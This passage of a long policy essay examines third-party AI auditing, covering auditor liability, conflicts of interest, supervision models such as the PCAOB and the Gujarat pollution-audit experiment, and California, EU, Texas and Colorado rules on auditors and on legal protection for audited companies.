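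The injuries at Rana Plaza were far worse than those in the PIP case, but the victims' legal position was weaker. European law required PIP to have its implants certified and set out what the notified body had to do. At Rana Plaza, a private contract determined what the auditor would examine, and the workers had no say in it. The decision is hard to fault as a reading of that contract, since Bureau Veritas may never have had engineers on site. But it also lets a company and its auditor protect the auditor from claims by leaving the most dangerous hazard out of the audit.

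### Who could sue over the hiring tool

The same rules would leave the rejected applicants with very little.

| Claimant | Loss | Main obstacle to suing the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the hiring tool | Lost customers, cost of repairs | Limits in the contract |
| Supermarket chain | Cost of settling discrimination claims | Showing that the auditor meant to guide buyers like it |
| Applicant over fifty | Lost pay | No physical injury, and never saw the report |
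| Patient harmed by hospital software | Heart damage | Showing that a better audit would have prevented it |

The ruling that lets Derek Mobley sue Workday as the employers' agent probably doesn't help the applicants either, because an auditor doesn't reject anyone.

If the audit covered only sex and race, the auditor has much the same defence as Bureau Veritas. The defence gets weaker if the auditor noticed a problem outside that scope, for example if it was calculating ratios for women and saw that the tool had rejected every applicant born before 1970. Cardozo criticised Touche, Niven for ignoring suspicious entries, and a court might well expect an AI auditor to warn its client about these rejections, even though the client hadn't hired it to look at age.

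An auditor can also write in its report that nobody except the developer may rely on it. This would probably defeat the supermarket chain's claim under section 552. It would do little to defeat the heart patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to it and the claim doesn't depend on having read the report. A clear description of what the auditor tested is more useful, because it limits what the auditor undertook to do. But if the auditor also sells the developer a badge with the word "safe" on it, *Hanberry* suggests a court might treat the badge as the auditor's assurance of safety.

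### Accepted methods and cause

Professionals who are sued usually argue that they did what other competent professionals do. AI auditors can't easily make this argument because they have few agreed methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that they may therefore face liability for giving false assurance. The lack of agreed methods also makes it hard for claimants to show that an audit was substandard.

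Following an accepted method may not protect an auditor from liability. Touche, Niven said it had checked about 200 invoices at random, but did not claim that these included any of the 17 false ones. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for ordinary accounts, but not for a large handwritten entry that the auditors knew nobody had verified. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another American court went further and held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radios, even though few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

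An auditor who used the method prescribed by New York's bias audit law would have a good defence. But if the auditor knew that the employer interviewed just the top tenth of applicants, a court might ask why the auditor looked only at who scored above the median.

Claimants must also prove that the bad audit caused their loss. Suppose a competent auditor had a 90% chance of finding the age gap, and the developer would then have had a 60% chance of fixing it in time. Each rejected applicant in the earlier example had an 11% chance of having lost an interview because of the bias. The chance that a good audit would have got any particular applicant an interview is therefore about 6% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06), far below the 50% that many courts require.

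With the same assumptions, the heart patient's figure starts at 54% and would fall below 50% if there were even a one-in-ten chance that she would have suffered the damage anyway. The women who sued TÜV in France avoided this problem because the courts accepted that a surprise visit would certainly have uncovered the fraud. That would be hard to show for most AI systems, because a developer can receive a bad audit report and keep selling the product.

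### Does the threat of lawsuits improve audits?

Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful that doesn't come from the company paying them. Without it, an auditor who passes everything may attract more customers.

Financial auditing provides some evidence that this works. American auditors face stricter liability when a company first sells shares to the public than in ordinary annual audits. In the first case, investors don't usually have to prove they relied on the accounts, and the auditor has to prove it was careful. In 2008, Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg found that companies' accounts were more conservative under the stricter rules and that auditors charged more. But conservative accounts are only an indirect sign of a good audit, and accountants had agreed standards to follow.

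Auditor liability also gives victims someone to sue if the company that hurt them has no money, as happened to PIP's victims. This argument is weaker for frontier AI because OpenAI and Google are far richer than any organisation that evaluates their models, so victims would gain little by suing the evaluator as well. It is stronger when the developer is a small company that sells hiring or medical software and could go bankrupt after one large claim.

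The main argument against liability is that an auditor's possible losses are out of proportion to its fees. Few AI evaluators, and probably no non-profit ones, could pay the €40 million that TÜV owed in provisional payments alone. If these evaluators left the market, most of the work would go to large accounting and certification firms, which may know less about AI. Even large firms can fail, as Laventhol & Horwath did in 1990. It was then one of the biggest American accounting firms, and it put much of the blame for its bankruptcy on lawsuits.

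Auditors who stay in the market may protect themselves by promising less. The Rana Plaza case shows how well a narrow contract can protect an auditor. Some auditors of Europe's online platforms gave no conclusion on the hardest questions, possibly for fear of liability. An auditor worried about lawsuits might also fill its report with so many warnings that readers couldn't tell which ones mattered.

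These problems are serious when the auditor and its client choose the scope. They are much smaller if a law sets a minimum scope and requires a conclusion on each point, because the auditor can't avoid liability by examining less. Making auditors liable without first setting a minimum scope could easily make audits worse.

### Caps, shared liability and insurance

Legislators can limit auditors' liability without removing it. Germany caps the damages a financial auditor must pay for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company. It raised the cap from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it for gross negligence, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020.

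A liability cap makes insurance easier to price and lets small firms stay in business, but it can leave victims with very little. If a €16 million cap had applied to TÜV, the 13,456 women in the Aix case would have received at most €1,189 each, less than half their provisional payments.

Proportionate liability makes each defendant pay only for its share of the blame. A 1995 American law on securities fraud applies this rule, with some exceptions, to defendants who did not knowingly break the law. The rule answers the complaint of TÜV's lawyer fairly well. But if a court found TÜV 20% to blame and PIP 80%, a woman with €16,555 of losses would receive €3,311 from TÜV and nothing from PIP, which went bankrupt. The rule therefore works much better when the developer can pay its own share, as the largest AI companies usually can.

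Compulsory insurance would help victims more than either of these limits, because it ensures a small auditor can pay something. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their member state accepts the liability, but it sets no minimum amount. For non-profit evaluators, the developer or the government could pay the premium as part of the cost of the audit. Insurers might also refuse to cover auditors who use poor methods, although they would first need a way to tell which methods are poor.

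Researchers who test AI systems without being hired to do so need different treatment from paid auditors. An academic who looks for racial bias in a chatbot and misses a different problem hasn't sold a certificate. Section 552 would seldom apply, because the academic rarely means to guide a particular group of buyers, but section 324A could, because it also covers unpaid work. A statute could protect researchers from claims over missed harm if they act in good faith, publish their methods and disclose who funded them. It should not protect someone who knowingly publishes false results, or a company that sells its approval to developers under the label of research.

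## How should auditors be supervised, paid and disciplined?

Courts can hold a careless auditor liable only after somebody has suffered a loss, and often not even then. A supervisor can act earlier, but it must deal with a conflict of interest in most auditing. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing clients.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners tend not to return to emissions testing stations that have failed their cars. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work when the client seemed likely to buy other services from them later. AI developers and online platforms can change auditors too, as X did after FTI Consulting issued negative conclusions.

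### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from Gujarat, the Indian state that also tested extra pollution inspections. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's private pollution auditors.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year and send the report to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they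 reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
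- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the other plants, the old system produced mostly unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

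The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that weren't paying them. This suggests that the firms already knew how to audit properly. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the average fall in emissions at 28%. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

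The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers if assignment weren't random.

Plant owners also had good reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study.

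### What carries over to AI

Repeat checks should work well for AI audits that consist of measurements. A second firm could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, or rerun hacking tests on the same model. The developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested, since it might replace that version within days.

Accuracy bonuses would work much less well for matters of judgement, such as whether a company's safety framework is adequate. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made them more consistent. If AI auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor on such questions, they would have a reason to give the answer they expected the second auditor to give. So it would be better to limit accuracy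 bonuses to measurements.

How often a regulator should re-check audits depends on how many clients an auditor has. Suppose a regulator re-checks each audit with a probability of 20%. A team that faked 15 audits in a year would have a 96% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96). But a firm that audits only two frontier developers would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could probably re-check part of every audit of them.

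Random assignment needs a large pool of competent auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study. Random assignment could also work for hiring-software audits, which are fairly standard and have many possible clients. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and a firm that is good at one may know little about the other. For these audits, a regulator could choose from a short list of specialists, or let the developer choose but forbid it to dismiss the auditor without permission.

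A common fund is easier to transfer to AI auditing than random assignment, since a levy on developers could pay for it. Setting the fee is the hard part, because nobody has much experience of what a thorough frontier audit costs, and too low a fee would repeat the problem of Gujarat's 24,000-rupee audits.

Honest AI audits may also change companies' behaviour less than honest pollution audits did. New York's bias audit law sets no passing score, so an employer has little to fear from the city if its auditor reports more honestly.

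### What changed in financial auditing after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and feared losing a lucrative client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Until then, American accountants had largely policed themselves. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine them or ban them from the industry. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The act also stopped auditors from selling some other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

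Companies still choose and pay their auditors, a basic conflict of interest that Congress did not end. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but it declined.

The evidence suggests that inspections improved audits. Among the studies that Raji and colleagues review, one found that auditors open to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. Another found that inspections drove some of the worst auditors out of the market. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the inspections were not assigned at random, and countries that keep American inspectors out may differ in other ways.

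Rotating audit partners seems to have helped less. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners noticed some old mistakes. But a new partner also has to learn how the company works, and this could be a serious drawback in AI, where an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems.

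Several studies found that tightening or loosening licensing requirements for accountants did not meaningfully change their quality. If AI auditing is similar, checking auditors' work will do more good than controlling who may enter the profession.

Inspections have not made bad audits rare. In 2023, more than 20 years after the act, PCAOB staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

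Auditors can also prepare for an inspection if they know what inspectors will look at. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former KPMG partners and PCAOB employees over a scheme to leak which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. Anyone who inspects AI auditors will have to keep secret which audits they will check and be careful about staff who hope to work for the firms they inspect.

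The collapse of Arthur Andersen shows how hard it is to punish a large auditor. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff. That left four global accounting firms able to audit the largest companies, down from five. A regulator will hesitate to ban one of the few competent frontier AI auditors, so it also needs milder penalties, such as fining an auditor, barring it from taking new clients or suspending individual staff.

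### California's register and designated experts

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates the public register, and SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires developers to be audited.

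| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the state to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the register to open; unregistered auditors may no longer sell or carry out covered AI audits |

Joining the register will be fairly easy. According to the final text on CalMatters, an auditor must pay a fee, list the laws under which it does audits, and describe its services, procedures and the standards it applies. It doesn't have to pass an exam. It must assign people who together have the skills for each job, but the state won't check this in advance. The register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

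AB 1405's rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may not:

- take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although it may accept a reasonable fee from the company
- audit its own work, such as a risk-testing system that it built for the developer
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
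- let the people doing the audit seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

AB 1405's ban on auditors accepting jobs is weaker than it was in an earlier draft. Under the version that California's Senate Judiciary Committee considered in July 2025, an auditor had to wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company. Under the final law, someone can apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favourable report. The law also has no list of forbidden services like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so an auditor that sells a developer unrelated consulting will probably argue that this doesn't impair its independence.

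Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency will run the register of auditors. It may investigate an auditor and obtain information after someone reports a violation, but AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections or repeat tests. It also sets no fines, and the agency can only remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to another authority.

New York's experience with its bias audit law suggests that few people will complain. The audited company has no reason to report a lenient auditor, and the public will rarely see the audit. An auditor's own staff are much more likely to know that a colleague skipped a test. AB 1405 bars auditors from preventing employees from reporting violations and from punishing those who do. The whole scheme may depend on this protection, which the legislature kept even though TechNet and other industry groups objected that existing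 laws already protected whistleblowers.

Licensed accountants and their firms can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm, but it also means accountants will judge whether other accountants did an AI audit properly, and the board may know very little about AI.

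The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the 2025 draft. It argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. AB 1405 now provides some of the rules of conduct, but it can't supply the standards. It requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, the agency will find it hard to discipline an auditor for poor work.

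SB 813 sets a higher bar for auditors who want the state to recognise their expertise. Its final text requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods for assessing risk and independence. An independent verification organisation (IVO) may charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, though an IVO will still know that it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

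The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These procedures must take account of failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any bad audit. But losing the designation won't automatically remove an auditor from the register, so a suspended IVO could continue to sell ordinary audits.

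An early draft on CalMatters included a legal protection for developers of certified models, but legislators dropped it. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure its customers or insurers, but if few do, a suspended IVO will lose very little business.

### Suspending and fining certifiers in Europe

Under Article 36 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that suspects a notified body of failing in its duties must investigate without delay and hear the body's side. If the authority concludes that the body has failed, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The European Commission can step in if a country doesn't act.

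A notified body also faces the Act's middle tier of fines, which are capped at €600,000 for a small firm with a turnover of €20 million.

| | US financial auditors | AI auditors on California's register | California's IVOs | EU notified bodies for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | PCAOB | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | An authority in each member state |
| Routine checks | Inspections at least every three years | None in the law | Yearly report by the IVO on its methods and funding | Monitoring, with no fixed schedule |
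| Fines | Yes | None in the law | None in the law | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Loss of status | Suspension or ban | Removal from the register | Suspension or termination | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |

The AI Act also covers a notified body's past work. A suspended body must tell the affected companies within ten days. The authority must assess how the failure affects the certificates the body has issued, and require the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted. Under California's AB 1405, an auditor's old reports would stay in circulation after its removal from the register, and the agency would have no duty to warn anyone who relied on them.

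Europe's powers over AI certifiers are largely untested, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers will still choose and pay their notified bodies, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. The threat of suspension will matter only for the minority of high-risk systems that need a notified body.

### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 scandal suggests how a sham audit might escape notice. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold AI software that helped companies show compliance with security and privacy standards, including SOC 2, a common security audit, and HIPAA, the US law on health data. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous author on the newsletter platform Substack accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve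 disputes the claims and says the reports resemble each other because the industry uses standard templates.

The first consequences for Delve came from the market. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed the company, quietly removed it from its directory, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors. The clients may have the most to lose, because some of them process Americans' health data and, if the reports were false, may have broken the law without knowing it.

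These were security and privacy audits, not audits of AI systems, and the allegations remain contested. If they are true, the fraud happened even though SOC 2 reports are supposed to come from licensed accountants working to professional standards. That would be a reason to doubt that California's register will be enough to prevent similar fraud.

AB 1405 might also not cover a company like Delve. It regulates whoever assesses the AI system, and probably not a company that only prepares the evidence and finds an auditor to sign off on it.

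A central archive of audit reports would make this kind of fraud easier to catch, because a regulator could quickly compare 500 reports from the same auditor, while a client who receives only one can't tell that it is a copy.

### Proposals for AI auditing

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues recommend that auditors file every result in a register that would be available in summary, either to the public or on request. They also propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that would set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors who violate them, and decide whether to require auditor rotation or ban auditors from selling other services. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the auditor.

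The evidence supports most of this, especially the changes in payment. An oversight board is also the most direct remedy for the lack of routine inspections in California. But the PCAOB inspects firms against fairly detailed standards that the accounting profession took decades to develop. An AI board would have to write its standards while enforcing them, and it could punish auditors for choices that seemed reasonable at the time. At first, it might do better to focus on misconduct that it can identify without a technical standard, such as reporting a test that never took place.

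*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance so that readers would know how much an audit could have found. The levels would also make discipline fairer, because a supervisor could hold each auditor to the level it had promised. But developers might buy the cheapest level and advertise that they had passed an independent audit. A law that requires audits should therefore set a minimum level for each kind of risk, which the Illinois law does not do.

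Independence also comes in degrees. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a protocol for audits of AI agents that grades it from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- who controls the auditor
- whether the auditor's AI tools share a model, software or hosting with the system under audit
- whether the company could have altered the evidence.

The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit.

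The question about shared tools is new, and matters because auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves. Suppose a developer's model and the auditor's model each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the auditor uses a closely related model, and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.9, both will miss it 18% of the time (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.18). Adding more auditors who use the same model helps little. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent auditors.

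These figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody knows the true correlation for most pairs of AI systems. But an auditor testing Claude should still not rely on Claude alone.

The grade for control of the auditor needs more caution. An outside firm paid by the company it audits gets a 2 out of 3. Gujarat's ordinary pollution auditors would have earned the same grade, and 29% of their readings were false passes. A 3 requires someone else to appoint and pay the auditor, roughly as in the experiment. Regulators should publish all three grades, because readers can't tell from a single low number whether the weakness lies in the money, the tools or the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that a high grade doesn't make an audit good, since an independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions.

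A supervisor also has to decide which auditors to examine first. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a national system for reporting incidents that involve algorithms, so that auditors and regulators can concentrate on the products that cause the most trouble. Such systems work in some other fields. For example, complaints about American nursing homes predicted the homes' results in later inspections. But the paper also notes that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, and that companies seldom disclose their use of algorithms. An incident database would therefore be better at detecting a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice than a hiring tool that rejects older applicants who don't know it was used.

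Incident reports could also help to discipline auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a food supplier that the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness. After a serious incident, a supervisor of AI auditors could similarly look up who had audited the system and examine that auditor's records and some of its other recent audits. It should not remove the auditor automatically, because no auditor could have foreseen some failures, such as the one that the new résumé template caused.

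## Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

Suppose the developer of the hospital software had hired an outside auditor, who passed the software a few months before it gave a heart attack patient a low priority. When the patient sues, the developer will want to tell the court about the audit. California considered giving audited companies almost complete protection from injury claims, but ended up giving them very little.

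### Four degrees of protection

The weakest protection is to treat the audit as evidence that the developer was careful. The jury decides how much weight to give it. The patient still has to prove that the developer was probably careless, and she can challenge the audit, for example by showing that the auditor never checked the error rate for women.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the patient shows otherwise. In a weak version, the court drops the assumption once she produces some credible evidence of carelessness. In a strong version, she has to persuade the jury that the developer was careless, perhaps to a higher standard than usual. A weak presumption changes little, because someone who alleges negligence has to prove it anyway.

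An affirmative defence lets a developer win a lawsuit by proving a particular fact, even if everything the patient suing it says is true. If that fact is only that the software had a valid certificate, the developer can win even after ignoring warnings.

Full immunity bars an injured person's claim, often before the developer has to hand over documents. A developer that relies on a defence instead has to raise and prove it.

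| Effect of a passed audit | What the developer must prove | What the patient must prove about care |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Nothing, but it can present the audit | That the developer was probably careless |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it passed the audit | The same, sometimes to a higher standard |
| Affirmative defence | That it passed the audit and met any other conditions | Nothing she proves will help, unless an exception applies |
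| Full immunity | That the immunity covers it | She has no claim to prove |

### Tugboats without radios

American courts usually choose the weakest option for companies that follow their industry's customs. The leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), went against a tugboat company whose industry had been slow to adopt radios. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios.

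Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually sensible, but he held that courts have the last word on what care requires. Reliable radios were cheap by then. Hand also thought there was no settled custom, since one company supplied radios, so he could have decided the case on narrower grounds.

Courts generally hold that a company that obeyed a safety regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more (Restatement (Second) of Torts, section 288C). If an AI audit standard covered only overall accuracy, a court could ask why a developer of hospital software hadn't compared the software's errors for men and women, which would have taken an afternoon.

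### When official approval blocks a lawsuit

Approval of a medical device can have a much stronger effect. In 1996, a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel needed emergency surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design and labelling.

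The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court ruled against the Riegels by eight votes to one. In 1976 Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them, and the court held that awarding damages under state law would impose such a requirement. It didn't hold that approval proves a manufacturer was careful. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

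The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full review of this kind. Most devices reach the market by a shorter route, where the FDA mainly checks that a device resembles one already on sale. This shorter review took about 20 hours on average, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that it did not block similar lawsuits. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices by the shorter route and 32 after a full review. Most AI medical software has taken the shorter route, so the heart patient could probably still sue in the United States.

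*Riegel* is therefore a poor precedent for protecting companies that pass a private audit. The catheter's protection came from an act of Congress and followed a long review by a public agency, and Medtronic could not choose a more lenient reviewer.

Even a review that thorough misses things. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling Sprint Fidelis, an FDA-approved wire that connects the heart to an implanted defibrillator, because it could fracture. A federal judge dismissed patients' lawsuits because of *Riegel*, and an appeals court agreed in 2010. Medtronic settled with patients for $268 million, but they had to negotiate while Medtronic was winning in court.

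### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 initially proposed strong protection for companies with certified AI. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers of AI models and applications. A certificate valid at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury told companies that certification could become a "strategic asset".

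The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". The defence covered the developer of a certified product and everyone who used it. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, because neither had meant to kill anyone.

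The committee expected the legal protection to discourage deployers from looking for dangers, since knowing about them might help to prove intent. It also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, and the worst penalty a bad certifier could face was losing its designation. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could write strong standards and keep them current. This is a decent argument for certification, but not for protecting certified companies from lawsuits by their victims. The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough reward.

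Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, pointed out that a developer can already tell a court it followed good standards. The association argued that victims shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's standards were bad. Industry groups also opposed the bill, even though its shield would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce said that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies.

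The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, and the committee then passed the bill by ten votes to none. The presumption would have protected only developers. It was close to the weakest kind, because a claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It also wouldn't have helped against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the developer took care.

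In January 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards and dropped the presumption. In July an Assembly committee added a clause that makes an audit following the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a legal claim that an AI system caused harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

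| Version | Effect of an audit or certificate | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | Fathom, 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Attorneys of California, three other advocacy groups |
| January 2026 | None stated | Fathom, 21 individuals | The same groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Abundance Institute |
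| July 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | Fathom, Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, Children Now and others | TechNet, a regional business association; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |

The January lists come from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). By July, the consumer lawyers and their allies were no longer listed as opponents. This was probably in large part because the bill no longer included the shield, though it had changed in other ways too.

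The final text of SB 813 kept the July clause but not the commission. The clause mostly confirms what courts could already do. It refers to an audit that somebody "performed", whether or not the company passed, so a claimant can also use a critical report against the developer.

In an August letter to McNerney, the Business Software Alliance (2026) objected even to this. It said the bill didn't explain who would identify the relevant standards or how a court would know which one applied. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case they were sued, although the bill calls audits voluntary. The association wanted a rule that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove fault. Legislators met this request only in part. The law doesn't create liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, but a claimant's lawyer may still ask why the company never had an audit.

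### Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado chose to protect companies from the state, not from the people they harm.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. A company isn't liable in such a case if it discovered the violation through means such as its own testing, feedback from others or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

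The protection encourages companies to look for problems. As earlier sections noted, company lawyers often resist audits because the findings could become evidence. In Texas, finding a violation through testing gives the company a defence. But the wording is too broad, because it requires the company to discover the violation and doesn't mention fixing it. Read literally, it would protect a developer that designed a chatbot to encourage suicide, found in testing that it did, and kept selling it. A court would probably try to avoid that reading.

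The act separately presumes that all defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", whether or not they follow a framework. This seems to add little, because the chapter contains no general duty of care and its main bans depend on intent. The supermarket chain's hiring tool probably wouldn't violate the act, since nobody meant it to reject older applicants. The applicants couldn't sue under the act, but it doesn't affect their claims under ordinary discrimination law.

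Colorado has abandoned the defences in its 2024 AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In a case by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if it complied with the law's detailed duties and the state's rules. The law also offered an affirmative defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and followed NIST's framework or a similar one. This defence was better than the Texas version because it required the company to fix the violation.

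None of this took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law has no duty of care, presumption or affirmative defence. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as a job application. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the decision.

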